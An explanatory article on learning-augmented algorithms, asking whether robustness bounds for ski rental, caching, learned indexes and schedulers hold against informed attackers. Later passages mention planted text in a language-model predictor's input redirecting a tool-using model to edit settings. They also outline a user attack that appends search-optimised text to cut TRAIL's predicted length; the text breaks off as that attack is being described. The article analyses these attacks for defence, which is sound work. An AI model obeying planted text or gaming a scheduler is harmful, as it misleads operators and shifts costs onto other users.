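# Do robustness proofs for algorithms with predictions hold against attackers who know the fallback rule?

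## How an algorithm uses a prediction it cannot trust

Algorithms with predictions, also called learning-augmented algorithms, act on advice about the unknown part of a problem without a guarantee that the advice is right. The advice usually comes from a machine-learned model. A web cache can use a forecast of which pages visitors will request next, and a cloud operator can use a forecast of tomorrow's load to decide how many servers to rent. A good forecast saves time or money. To limit the damage from a bad one, many systems keep a fallback, a classical method that ignores forecasts. Researchers prove limits on how badly these algorithms can perform under every possible prediction.

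Suppose an attacker wants the system to run badly. The system follows its prediction up to a point set by a published rule, which the attacker has read. The attacker can, for example, send requests or shift a few of the readings behind the forecast, but cannot rewrite the software. How much the theorem protects the operator depends on exactly what it covers, which can be shown with a simple example, the ski-rental problem.

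### Ski rental

In an online problem, an algorithm has to act before it has seen the whole input. The standard teaching example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, without knowing how many days the season will last. If the season lasts x days, the lowest possible cost in hindsight, written OPT, is the smaller of x and B. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) point out in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* that the same choice between a short-term and a long-term option arises in renting cloud servers and acknowledging internet packets.

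The competitive ratio is an algorithm's cost divided by the optimal cost, OPT, in the worst case over all inputs. If renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs B, the best deterministic plan without a forecast is to rent for B−1 days and buy on day B. With B=100, the worst case is a season that ends on day 100. The skier has then paid 99 in rent and 100 for the skis, while buying on the first day would have cost only 100. The ratio is 1.99, and it approaches 2 as B grows. A plan that picks the purchase day at random can lower the expected ratio to about 1.58.

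Next the skier gets a forecast of y days. The simplest plan is to trust it, buying on the first day if y is at least B and renting throughout otherwise. Kumar and colleagues show that this costs at most OPT + η, where the prediction error η is the gap between y and x. An exact forecast therefore gives a ratio of 1, but the loss from a wrong forecast has no upper limit. If the forecast is 10 days and the season lasts 10,000, the skier pays 10,000 in rent for skis that cost 100 to buy.

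In the repaired algorithm, the skier chooses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1 before the season starts. If the forecast is at least B days, the skier buys at the start of day λB; otherwise, the skier buys at the start of day B/λ (rounding up in both cases). A long forecast makes the purchase earlier and a short one makes it later, but either way the skier buys if the season lasts long enough.

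Three measures describe how well such a rule does.

- **Consistency** is the competitive ratio when the prediction is exact. Here it is 1+λ.
- **Robustness** is the competitive ratio guaranteed for every instance and every prediction. Here it is 1+1/λ.
- **Smoothness** is a bound that grows with the size of the error. Here it is 1+λ+η/((1−λ)·OPT), and the robustness bound takes over once this exceeds it.

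*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) defines consistency and robustness using ALG(x,y), the algorithm's cost when the truth is x and the prediction is y, and OPT(x), the optimal cost. Consistency is the largest value of ALG(x,x)/OPT(x) over all x, and robustness is the largest value of ALG(x,y)/OPT(x) over all x and y. The definition of robustness puts no condition on where y came from.

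If B=100 and λ=1/2, the skier buys on day 50 after a long forecast and on day 200 after a short one. When a long forecast is right, the skier pays 49 in rent plus 100 to buy, which is 149 against an optimum of 100 and within the consistency bound of 1.5. When a short forecast is right, the skier rents throughout, which is optimal. If the forecast is long but the season ends on day 50, just after the skier buys, the skier pays 149 against an optimum of 50, a ratio of 2.98. If the forecast is short but the season lasts until day 200 or beyond, the skier pays 299 against an optimum of 100, a ratio of 2.99. Both ratios are just under the robustness bound of 3.

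The parameter buys one guarantee at the expense of the other, as these values for B=100 show.

| λ | Purchase day, long forecast | Purchase day, short forecast | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

At λ=1 the rule ignores the forecast and is the same as the classical one. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast, though some papers use the opposite convention. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that this trade-off is essentially the best available, because as B grows, no deterministic rule can improve on one column without worsening the other.

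Between the two extremes, the damage depends on the size of the error. Benomar and Perchet tighten the smoothness bound for this rule by replacing the factor 1/(1−λ) with 1+λ, so at λ=1/2 the ratio is at most 1.5+1.5·η/OPT. Suppose the forecast is 100 days and the season lasts 99. The skier pays 149 when the optimal cost is 99, a ratio of about 1.51, so the one-day error does almost no harm. Some other algorithms in the field are brittle, meaning that a tiny error can push them from the consistency bound to the robustness bound.

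Kumar and colleagues also ran simulations with B=100, drawing the season's length uniformly between 1 and 400 days and adding normally distributed noise to make the forecast. With 10,000 trials at each noise level, the λ=1/2 rule had a lower average ratio than the classical randomised plan until the noise reached a standard deviation of 200 days. The rule tolerated large random errors, but this has little bearing on someone who deliberately picks a season that ends on day 50, because the simulation averaged over seasons and errors that were drawn at random.

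In the teaching slides *Three Flavors of Predictions in Online Algorithms*, Purohit calls advice of this sort a fortune cookie, which comes with no information about how often it is right. Purohit contrasts it with a weatherman, whose accuracy the algorithm can estimate from past performance and exploit. An attack can turn a weatherman into a fortune cookie, since a success rate measured under ordinary conditions may not hold when someone is tampering with the inputs.

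### Where the framework came from

The field took its present form in 2018. Mahdian, Nazerzadeh and Saberi had shown in 2012 how to combine an optimistic algorithm with a cautious one, but they assumed that a good optimistic algorithm was available and did not tie the guarantee to the size of the prediction error. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii tied the guarantee to this error in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (2018). They treated the predictor as a black box and sought an algorithm that does well when the error is small and never does much worse than the best classical method.

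Searching a sorted list is a simple example. A model guesses an item's position, and the search starts there and moves outwards in growing jumps until it has passed the item. If the guess is off by ε places, the search takes about 2·log ε steps. Since ε cannot exceed the length of the list, even a useless guess leads to at most about twice as many steps as ordinary binary search.

Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina presented the ski-rental rule at the NeurIPS conference later that year, and most papers now use their definitions of consistency and robustness. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's earlier paper uses "robust" for what is now called smoothness and "competitive" for what is now called robustness.

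In an early paper on algorithms with predictions, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii briefly mention adversarial examples, inputs crafted to fool a model, as one reason a prediction may be far from the truth. They treat these like any other source of error. Their bounds depend on the size of the error, and they do not model who caused it or how much effort that took.

### Three ways to combine a prediction with a classical method

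The ski-rental rule is an example of the first design, a single rule tuned by λ. The forecast selects one of two purchase days and the skier keeps to that day, so the rule has no explicit fallback for an attacker to trigger.

A second design makes one random draw at the start, running the algorithm that follows the prediction with probability 1−λ and the classical one with probability λ. This works as intended when the prediction is exact, because the expected cost is the weighted average of the two algorithms' costs. Zhao and colleagues explain that it fails as protection because the average has no cap if the prediction-follower's cost has none. In the 10,000-day season with a 10-day forecast, an even draw between blind trust and the classical plan costs about 5,100 in expectation, 51 times the optimum. The mixture includes a classical method but no fallback rule, since a system that has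 drawn the wrong branch stays on it to the end.

Only the third design, switching while running, has an explicit fallback with a threshold. The caching algorithm of Lykouris and Vassilvitskii is the original example. A cache holds k pages in fast memory. A request for any other page is a miss, and the system must then evict a page to make room. The best page to evict is the one whose next request is furthest in the future, so a natural approach is to predict when each page will next be requested and evict the one with the latest predicted time.

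Following predictions blindly can cause many unnecessary cache misses. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii construct an example with a two-page cache and a repeating pattern in which page *a* is requested once and then pages *b* and *c* alternate. The predictor makes two mistakes per repetition, and the important one is predicting that *a* will be requested again almost immediately. The algorithm therefore keeps *a* and repeatedly swaps *b* and *c*. If each repetition has 101 requests, the algorithm incurs 100 misses per repetition, while the optimum incurs 2.

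Their remedy, Predictive Marker, builds on a classical method called Marker. Marker works in phases, marks each page when a request for it arrives, and evicts only unmarked pages, which it picks at random. Predictive Marker picks the unmarked page by forecast instead, and keeps count of how that is going:

1. A page that did not appear in the previous phase arrives and forces an eviction. This starts a chain.
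2. If the evicted page comes back during the same phase, the forecast was wrong. Its return forces another eviction, which joins the chain.
3. While the chain is no longer than H_k = 1+1/2+…+1/k, the forecast chooses the page to evict. Beyond that length, chance does.

For a cache of 100 pages, H_k is about 5.2, so the sixth eviction in a chain is the first random one. The next chain starts with the prediction again. An attacker who reads the algorithm learns its fallback rule (when to leave the prediction and when to return), its switching threshold and its fallback. Whatever the predictor does, the expected competitive ratio is at most 4·H_k, or about 21 for this cache, compared with roughly 9 for plain Marker. The operator therefore accepts a worst-case bound about twice as high in return for good performance when the predictions are good.

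The threshold is on the length of the chain because the system can measure that length, while it can measure the prediction error only afterwards, if ever. Any fallback rule has to use a measurable stand-in for the error, and an attacker who can influence the stand-in can influence when the algorithm falls back.

*Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) extends switching to a very broad class of problems, in which a system moves between states and incurs costs both for moving and for being in a bad state. Its algorithm simulates a prediction-follower and a classical algorithm side by side and switches between them according to the costs each has accumulated. If the classical algorithm has ratio α, the deterministic version achieves a ratio of 9·min{α, 1+4η/OFF}, where OFF is the cost of a good solution found in hindsight and η measures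 how far the predicted states were from that solution's states. This generality weakens the guarantee, which is still 9 with perfect predictions. A randomised version brings the 9 down close to 1, but adds a fixed cost that grows with the distance between states. Switching usually adds cost, as does recourse, the revision of decisions already made.

An algorithm can sometimes avoid the switch by running two methods at once. To schedule jobs of unknown length on one machine, Kumar and colleagues give part of the processor to the job with the shortest predicted length and share the rest equally among all jobs. If each method gets half the processor, the total of the completion times is at most 1.5 times the optimum when the predictions are exact and at most 4 times the optimum however wrong they are. This relies on being able to pause and resume jobs without overhead, and it doesn't carry over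 directly to caching, where a page can't be partly evicted.

Each of these guarantees applies only to the algorithm it was proved for. Zhao and colleagues warn against extending them to the circuit breakers and default settings that operators add to real systems. A monitor that reverts to a safe mode when costs look high may be sensible engineering, but it has no guaranteed competitive ratio without a proof.

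### Describing the attacker

In security research, a threat model states what the attacker can do and what the defence is supposed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities into access and budget, which makes four parts.

The attacker's goal that matters most here is to make a service slow, expensive or unusable without making its answers wrong, which is called an availability attack. A cache under this kind of attack still returns the right pages, but late. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists "availability breakdown" as one of three main attacker objectives, next to integrity violations and privacy compromises. This category includes attacks that increase a model's energy use or response time and require only the ability to send queries.

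**Knowledge** is what the attacker has learned about the system, such as the value of λ, the switching threshold or the predictor's weights, and **access** is what the attacker can change. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) distinguishes the two, and they can differ in practice. For example, someone may know every line of a caching algorithm but be able to affect it only by requesting pages.

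The **budget** is the most an attacker can change, counted in units such as inserted keys or altered readings. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats such limits as part of an attacker's capability, along with computing effort. For the skier with B=100 and λ=1/2 in a 200-day season, an unaltered forecast of 105 days is far too low but still leads to the right decision, at a cost of 149. An attacker with a budget of 6 days can lower that forecast to 99, which counts as a short season and raises the cost to 299. If the unaltered forecast had been 200, the attacker would have needed a budget of 101 days.

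Without these details, the measured results of an attack are hard to interpret. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that success rates cannot be compared directly across different threat models. Interpretation is also harder because "robustness" has two meanings. In the study of adversarial examples, it usually means that a model withstands input changes below a given size, whereas for algorithms with predictions it means that the algorithm's cost is bounded however large the prediction error is.

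The usual practice is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and Claude Shannon built the same assumption into his mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. They argue that the designer should assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence, and that testing against attackers who lack it has very limited value.

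The algorithm may still keep some values secret. Carlini and colleagues say a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The trust parameter λ fails the second test, because anyone who knows that B=100 and sees the skier buy on day 50 can work out that λ is 1/2. Predictive Marker's threshold is no better as a secret, because it depends only on the cache size.

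A rule that uses fresh randomness can keep its guarantee against an attacker who knows the rule. Kumar and colleagues have a second ski-rental rule that draws the purchase day from a published probability distribution, so an attacker can know the distribution but not the day. At λ=ln(3/2), its consistency is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for the deterministic rule at λ=1/2, and its robustness is about 3.1 when B=100. (The 2018 version of the paper gave a slightly lower robustness figure because of an error that was later corrected.) The proof assumes an oblivious attacker, who fixes the length of the season before the skier draws the day.

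## What a bound over all predictions implies for an attacker

A robustness theorem describes a worst case without reference to attackers. A short argument shows that it covers them too, and this argument is valid for deterministic algorithms. How useful the result is to an operator depends on the argument's unstated premises.

### The argument

An algorithm with robustness r satisfies ALG(x,y) ≤ r·OPT(x) for every instance x and every prediction y. An attacker who tampers with the prediction replaces y with another prediction y′. The bound also covers y′, so the cost after the attack is still at most r·OPT(x). The skier with λ=1/2 pays at most three times the optimum, whether the prediction came from a poor model or an attacker.

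Knowing the rule does not get the attacker past this limit. The cost of a deterministic algorithm depends only on x and y, so the worst pair is the same whoever looks for it. An attacker who has read the code can find that pair quickly, while an ignorant one might never hit on it, but neither can do worse damage than the worst pair does. The same holds if the attacker sends predictions one at a time and watches how the algorithm responds to each. By the end there is one complete instance and one complete list of predictions, and a theorem about all such lists already covers it. (Randomised algorithms need more care, because watching them can reveal random choices that the proof treats as hidden.)

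Some of the field's definitions lend themselves to this reading. In *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019) explicitly worried that a malicious party could take control of the source of advice. They define the ratio for untrusted advice as the largest ratio of cost to optimal cost over all inputs and advice strings, and assume that a malicious adversary writes the string. *Competitive Sequencing with Noisy Advice* (2021) likewise defines robustness as the ratio when an adversary chooses the advice to do the most damage.

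Consistency and smoothness give much less protection. Consistency applies only to exact predictions, and an attacker can ensure that the prediction is wrong. A smoothness bound still holds, but it depends on the error η, which the attacker influences. Zhao and colleagues note that when people who understand a predictor can manipulate its inputs, the error depends on their choices and is no longer fixed.

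### What the argument takes for granted

The bound applies only if the attacker changes nothing except what the theorem allows to vary, which in ski rental is the season and the forecast. The theorem treats the price B, the trust parameter λ and the skier's count of the days as given. In software, λ is probably a line in a settings file. If an attacker changes it from 1/2 to 1/100, the skier waits until day 10,000 to buy after a short forecast, and a season that long costs 10,099 instead of 299. If the attacker freezes the day counter instead, the skier never buys and rents for the whole season. The theorem is still true in both cases, but after the first change the skier is following a different rule, whose robustness is 101, and after the second the skier is following no rule that the theorem covers.

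This boundary is harder to enforce when the predictor is a language model. A theorem covers a defined set of predictions, such as numbers of days, so the system has to convert the model's free text into that form before the theorem can apply. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model's input may include filenames or log lines written by an attacker, and that such text can redirect a model that has access to tools. The robustness bound still holds if the planted text only changes the number of days, but it no longer helps if the text leads the model to edit the settings file.

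A similar problem arises when one component's output feeds into another. Each component's theorem bounds its cost relative to the optimal cost on the input it received, and an attacker upstream may have raised that optimal cost. Suppose the second of two components is 3-robust, and tampering with the first can make the second's optimal cost four times the first's. The second component's cost can then reach 12 times the first's optimal cost without violating the second's theorem. Zhao and colleagues derive a bound for chains of components by multiplying the last component's robustness by one such factor for each link, but these factors can't be derived from the components' own guarantees.

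The theorem must also bound the cost that matters to the operator. The ski-rental bound covers rent and the purchase price, but not the expense of producing the forecast or changing course. A bound on a total can also miss harm to individuals. *Jumping the Line* (Dai, Shahout and Sharif, 2026) describes users who make their own requests look short to a language-model scheduler to get served ahead of others.

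Finally, the bound has to be low enough to rule something out. For Predictive Marker, the caching algorithm that falls back on random evictions, the bound is about 21 times the optimal number of misses with a 100-page cache. If the best possible eviction policy misses on 5% of requests, the bound is above 100% and rules out nothing. It is useful only when the optimal miss rate is below about 4.8%.

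Designers can sometimes lower the cap with only a small loss in performance when the advice is correct. In bin packing, where an algorithm packs arriving items into as few bins as possible, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a family of algorithms with an adjustable level of risk. At the riskiest setting, the ratio is 1.5 with correct advice and 6 with malicious advice. A less risky setting raises the ratio with correct advice to 1.55 and lowers the ratio with malicious advice to 5.1.

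### An attacker who controls only the forecast

The skier in the earlier example, with B=100 and λ=1/2, buys on day 50 or day 200. If the attacker can send any forecast but cannot change the length of the season, the skier's choice depends only on which side of 100 the forecast falls, so the attacker has only one false forecast to consider for each season.

| Season (days) | Optimal cost | Cost with true forecast | Cost with false forecast | False cost ÷ optimum | False cost ÷ true cost |
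|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 149 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 149 | 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 100 | 149 | 299 | 2.99 | 2.01 |

In the 20-day season the attack has no effect, because the season ends before either purchase day. In the 100-day season it saves the skier 49, because a true forecast leads the skier to buy on day 50, while a false one leads the skier to rent throughout, which is optimal.

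A false forecast has no effect in seasons shorter than 50 days. In a 50-day season it costs the skier an extra 99, and this extra cost falls to 50 in a 99-day season. The forecast saves the skier money in seasons of 100 to 148 days and makes no difference at 149. In longer seasons, the extra cost grows by 1 with each additional day until it jumps to 150 at 200 days, where it stays.

The two highest ratios in the table come from the worst cases in Kumar and colleagues' proof, and each requires both a bad season and a bad forecast. This attacker controls only the forecast, so the robustness bound may overstate how high the attacker can push the ratio.

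How pessimistic the bound of 3 is depends on the seasons the skier meets. Suppose every length from 1 to 400 days is equally likely, as in the simulations by Kumar and colleagues. With true forecasts, the λ=1/2 skier pays about 124 on average, against an average optimum of 88. An attacker who knows nothing about the coming season can raise the average to 200 by always sending a short forecast. An attacker who knows each season's length in advance can raise it only a little further, to 212, which is about 2.4 times the average optimum and not far below the bound.

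At a resort where seasons last between 1 and 150 days, the same attack of always sending a short forecast lowers the skier's average cost from 84 to about 76. The attacker does better by always sending a long forecast, but this raises the average only to 108, about 1.6 times the average optimum. The rule and the theorem are the same at both resorts. An operator with records of past instances can do this calculation, which is probably more informative than the bound alone if the attacker really cannot influence the instances.

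A higher bound doesn't necessarily mean more damage on a particular instance, either. A skier with λ=1/10 trusts the forecast far more than one with λ=1/2 and has a robustness of 11 instead of 3. If the forecast falsely predicts a short season and the season lasts 200 days, the skier with λ=1/10 pays only 200, because they planned to buy on day 1,000. The skier with λ=1/2 buys on the last day and pays 299. The more trusting skier pays more only if the season lasts longer than 299 days.

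No deterministic rule can both benefit fully from good forecasts and escape this kind of attack. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this, and their proof shows how to carry out the attack. Take B=100 and a rule that pays at most 1.49 times the optimum when its advice is correct. In a 150-day season the optimum is 100, so the skier may pay at most 149 and must buy by day 50. Now give the skier the same advice before a season that ends on the purchase day. The skier cannot tell the two seasons apart before buying. If the purchase falls on day 50, the skier pays 149 against an optimum of 50, a ratio of 2.98, and an earlier purchase makes the ratio higher still. The attacker can reuse a correct forecast from a longer season, but this attack also requires the season to end on the day the skier buys.

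### Damage compared with the optimum and with normal cost

Robustness compares the cost under attack with the optimal cost. An operator is more likely to notice an increase over the normal cost, which is the cost without interference. The last two columns of the table give both ratios. In the 200-day season they differ by a factor of about 1.5, because the skier's normal cost was 149 and the optimum was 100.

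If the attacker changes only the prediction, the robustness bound limits the algorithm's cost relative to both the optimum and its normal cost. The attack doesn't change the optimum, and the normal cost is never below the optimum. So if the cost under attack is at most r times the optimum, it is also at most r times the normal cost.

This no longer follows when the attacker can change the instance. Suppose the season would have lasted 20 days and, with a true forecast, cost the skier 20. The attacker stretches it to 200 days but keeps the forecast short, and the skier pays 299. That is 2.99 times the new optimum, as the theorem allows, but about 15 times the normal cost. Most of the increase comes from lengthening the season. In the cloud version of the problem, where the season is the life of a workload, sending extra traffic could have the same effect. A competitive ratio does not measure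 this part of the damage, since even the best possible algorithm would have to handle the extra traffic.

The gap between the two comparisons can be very large for learned indexes, database structures that use a fitted model to find records. One, the PGM-index, approximates the positions of sorted keys with straight line segments, starting a new segment whenever the error would exceed a limit ε. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) insert keys that force the index to start new segments early. In their smallest illustration, with ε=1, two extra keys turn one segment into three. On larger datasets, adding 10% more keys enlarged the index by up to 120 times. Their attacker knows all the legitimate keys and acts before the database builds the index.

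The attack does not break the PGM-index's worst-case guarantee, which is that an index of n keys has at most n/(2ε) segments. For 1.1 million keys and ε=64, that allows about 8,600 segments, so an index that needed 50 before the attack could grow 120-fold to 6,000 and still be within it. The guarantee limits size rather than a competitive ratio, but the difficulty is the same. Sato and colleagues write that it "does not imply robustness against poisoning". People choose the PGM-index because it usually performs far better than its worst case, and the attacker destroys that advantage. A B+-tree, a standard database index, uses space roughly in proportion to the number of keys, so 10% more keys should take only about 10% more space.

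Studies that measure attacks mostly compare performance under attack with normal performance. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) divides a model's squared error on poisoned and legitimate keys together by its error on the legitimate keys alone, and finds increases of up to 100 times. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) measures lookup times in ALEX, a learned index that adapts as data arrives. Keys planted before construction had almost no effect, with lookups taking 0.855 to 1.029 times as long as in the clean index. In two other attacks, lookup times peaked at 2.7 to 2.8 times those of the clean index.

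This choice is practical because an operator can run the same workload with and without the attack, as Dai and colleagues did with their scheduler, whereas computing the optimum requires the whole input in hindsight and may be difficult even then. ALEX has no robustness theorem, but its slowdown is still easy to measure. A measured slowdown gives only a lower bound on the harm, since a cleverer attacker may do more, while a robustness theorem gives an upper bound on a different ratio. A measured slowdown of 2.8 and a robustness bound of 3 therefore do not show that an attack has nearly reached the theoretical limit.

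### Bounds for a particular prediction

Two rules can have the same consistency and robustness but lead to quite different costs after the same false forecast. Benomar and Perchet study a family of ski-rental rules under which the skier buys on day λB after a long forecast, but the purchase day after a short forecast varies. With B=100 and λ=1/2, that day can be anywhere from 100 to 200, while consistency stays at 1.5 and robustness at 3. If a 200-day season is falsely forecast to be short, the skier pays 199 by buying on day 100, 249 on day 150 and 299 on day 200.

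Buying on day 100 looks clearly better, and it is essentially what Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend, but it makes small errors near 100 days expensive. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 100, this skier buys on the final day and pays 199, whereas a skier who waits until day 150 or 200 pays only 100. Benomar and Perchet find that buying later improves smoothness but worsens average performance. An operator worried about large false forecasts and one worried about small errors might reasonably choose different members of the family.

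The usual robustness figure does not show such differences because it takes the worst case over all predictions. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call this "unnecessarily conservative" and compute a separate bound for each prediction. Their prediction-specific robustness is the largest value of ALG(x,y)/OPT(x) over all instances x, for a fixed prediction y. Prediction-specific consistency is the largest value over only the instances for which y is correct.

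An attacker learns little from the separate bounds for the standard ski-rental rule. Li and colleagues show that its robustness is 1+1/λ whether the forecast is short or long, so at λ=1/2 both caps are 3. They then design a rule that lowers the cap wherever possible without giving up consistency. With B=100 and λ=1/2, this rule works as follows.

| Forecast (days) | Purchase day | Consistency for this forecast | Robustness for this forecast |
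|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 100 to 149 | The day after the forecast ends | 1 to 1.49 | 2 to 2.49 |
| 150 or more | 50 | 1.5 | 3 |

The overall guarantees are still 1.5 and 3, but the skier now knows more after receiving the forecast. If the forecast is 80 days, for instance, the cost cannot exceed 1.99 times the optimum, however long the season lasts.

The attacker can read the same table. An attacker who also controls the season should forecast at least 150 days and end the season on day 50, because only those forecasts have a cap of 3. For an attacker who cannot change the season, picking the forecast with the highest cap can be a mistake. In a 200-day season, a forecast of 150 days or more is accurate enough to lead to the right decision, and the skier pays 149. The most harmful forecast is 149 days, which delays the purchase until day 150 and raises the cost to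 249. This attacker has to work out what the skier would pay under each forecast for the given season, as is done here for the same four seasons as before.

| Season (days) | Cost with true forecast | Most harmful forecast (days) | Cost with that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | None has any effect | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 or more | 149 |
| 100 | 100 | Under 100 | 199 |
| 200 | 149 | 149 | 249 |

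The improved rule reduces the worst-case cost in a 200-day season from 299 to 249. But in a 100-day season, it lets an attacker raise the cost from 100 to 199 by changing a true forecast of 100 days to 99. The attacker could not do this under the standard rule, where a false forecast lowers the cost from 149 to 100.

The improved rule still seems the better choice against an attacker who doesn't know how long the season will last. If all lengths from 1 to 400 days are equally likely, the most harmful fixed forecast is 149 days, which raises the average cost from 121 to 184. The corresponding increase under the standard rule was from 124 to 200.

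Li and colleagues tested the two rules with B=100 and λ=1/2 on seasons drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000 days. Some forecasts were exact, and the others had random errors with a standard deviation of 500 days. The improved rule had a lower average ratio than both the standard rule and the classical one. As in the earlier simulations, the errors were random, so no attacker was deliberately choosing 149.

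### What a loose bound is still worth

The theorem is still useful for security, even though it may overstate what a weak attacker can do and doesn't cover everything a strong one can do. The alternative to a robust rule is often to trust the predictions completely, and then the damage has no limit.

When the forecast wrongly predicts a short season, the cost of trusting it blindly grows with the length of the season. In a 200-day season, a skier who trusts it blindly pays 200, less than the 299 that the λ=1/2 skier pays. In a 1,000-day season, blind trust costs 1,000, while the λ=1/2 skier still pays 299. An attacker therefore gains nothing against the λ=1/2 skier by extending the season past day 200, and that skier can set aside 299 at the start, knowing it will be enough.

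This certainty depends partly on the fact that the optimal cost in ski rental never exceeds the purchase price of 100, so a bound on the ratio also bounds the total bill. In caching, the optimal number of misses grows with the number of requests, so an attacker who keeps sending requests can cause any number of misses, even in a robust cache. The operator needs a separate limit on traffic to cap the total number of misses.

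The protection can also worsen performance when nobody is attacking. Li and colleagues applied randomised ski-rental rules to power management, where a device must decide how long to stay on while idle before going to sleep. On storage traces from a smartphone, blindly trusting the predictions did better than their robust rule when the predictions were very accurate, but otherwise the robust rule had the lowest cost ratios.

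Whether to use the forecast depends on how often an attacker can falsify it. In a 200-day season, the classical skier ignores the forecast and pays 199. The λ=1/2 skier pays 149 after a true forecast and 299 after a false one, which is 50 less or 100 more than the classical skier. Over many such seasons, the λ=1/2 rule is cheaper if the attacker falsifies fewer than one forecast in three.

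## Users who manipulate the prediction for their own gain

The attacker in the ski-rental example only gains the skier's higher bill from a false forecast, but other attackers manipulate forecasts to benefit themselves. They can do this because many predictors compute the forecast from something the user supplies. For example, if a service reads each request to estimate how long it will take, and serves short requests first, every user has a reason to make their requests look short.

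A robustness bound still applies, but it limits the total waiting time across all users, and a user who jumps the queue mostly shifts waiting time onto others.

### A long job that looks short

Suppose eleven jobs are waiting for one machine, ten of length 1 and one of length 10. The scheduler tries to minimise the sum of the completion times, so it should run the shortest jobs first. The short jobs then finish at times 1 to 10 and the long job at time 20, for a total of 75. If the owner of the long job makes that job look shorter than the rest, it runs first and finishes at time 10. The short jobs then finish at times 11 to 20, and the total is 165.

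The lie halves the owner's wait from 20 to 10 and raises the mean wait for a short job from 5.5 to 15.5. The total wait is 2.2 times the optimum. A 4-robust guarantee would allow a total of up to 300 for these jobs, so this outcome is well within the guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues show that running jobs strictly in order of predicted length has no such guarantee, because no constant bounds the ratio of its total to the optimum. If the disguised job has length 1,000, the short jobs wait 1,005.5 on average and the total is over 10 times the optimum. The table returns to a disguised job of length 10 and compares this method with equal sharing, which ignores predictions, and with Kumar and colleagues' 4-robust rule, which gives each of those two methods half the processor.

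| Rule | Long job finishes, honest → disguised | Short jobs' mean wait, honest → disguised | Total ÷ optimum, honest → disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted first | 20 → 10 | 5.5 → 15.5 | 1 → 2.2 |
| 4-robust rule | 20 → 18.3 | 7.3 → 19.5 | 1.24 → 2.84 |
| Equal shares, no predictions | 20 → 20 | 11 → 11 | 1.73 → 1.73 |

Lying saves the long job's owner 1.7 units of time under the robust rule, compared with 10 under shortest-first, but it harms the other users more. This is because the long job takes more than half the machine until time 18.3, while the ten short jobs share the rest and all finish near the end.

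The theorem bounds the total, not each user's share of it. This rule also protects individual users, because each of the eleven jobs always gets at least 1/22 of the processor. A job of length 1 therefore finishes by time 22, even if the disguised job has length 1,000. Another 4-robust algorithm might not provide this protection, which comes from the reserved share of the processor.

The damage also depends on how many users lie. Under shortest-first, suppose all eleven owners lower their predictions to the same minimum and the scheduler breaks ties at random. The long job then waits 15 on average and the short jobs 10.5, for an average total of 120. This total is lower than with one liar, but the predictions no longer help the scheduler order the jobs. The error depends on how users respond to each other as well as to the system. Zhao and colleagues list such strategic error among the field's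 open problems.

### What is proved about language-model schedulers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the service running it does not know in advance how long the answer will be. Many services handle requests in order of arrival, so short requests can get stuck behind long ones. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) presents TRAIL, a scheduler that predicts the length of each answer and favours requests with the least predicted work left. After each token, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to update the estimate. In the paper's tests, mean latency was 1.66 to 2.01 times lower than with vLLM, a leading serving system that takes requests in order of arrival.

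TRAIL can pause a request to run a shorter one, but the paused request still takes up scarce GPU memory. TRAIL therefore no longer pauses a request once it has produced a fixed fraction of its initially predicted length, 0.8 by default.

TRAIL has no robustness theorem. Shahout and colleagues derive a formula for the mean response time of a simplified version with a single server and requests that arrive at random. The formula assumes that each request's true and predicted lengths are drawn independently of other requests from a fixed distribution. An attacker who chooses the errors changes that distribution, so the formula doesn't limit the harm. The formula also leaves out memory. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) points out that real serving systems also differ from queueing theory because they process many requests at once and use resources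 to predict lengths and pause requests.

Other scheduling algorithms have worst-case guarantees. The 4-robust rule of Kumar and colleagues applies to a single machine with all jobs present at the start. *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) is closer to language-model serving. Its algorithm has a log-scale competitive ratio for total latency when the predictor gives a minimum and maximum length for each request. The algorithm uses the minimum as its first estimate and revises that estimate as the answer grows. An attacker would presumably try to push the whole predicted range below the true length.

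### The attack on TRAIL

Dai and colleagues, one of whom also worked on TRAIL, tested whether users could exploit the system. The attacker adds a short piece of text to their own request but cannot change the software, the scheduling policy or anyone else's request. While preparing the text, the attacker has full access to the model and the length predictor, and runs an automated search for wording that lowers the predicted length.

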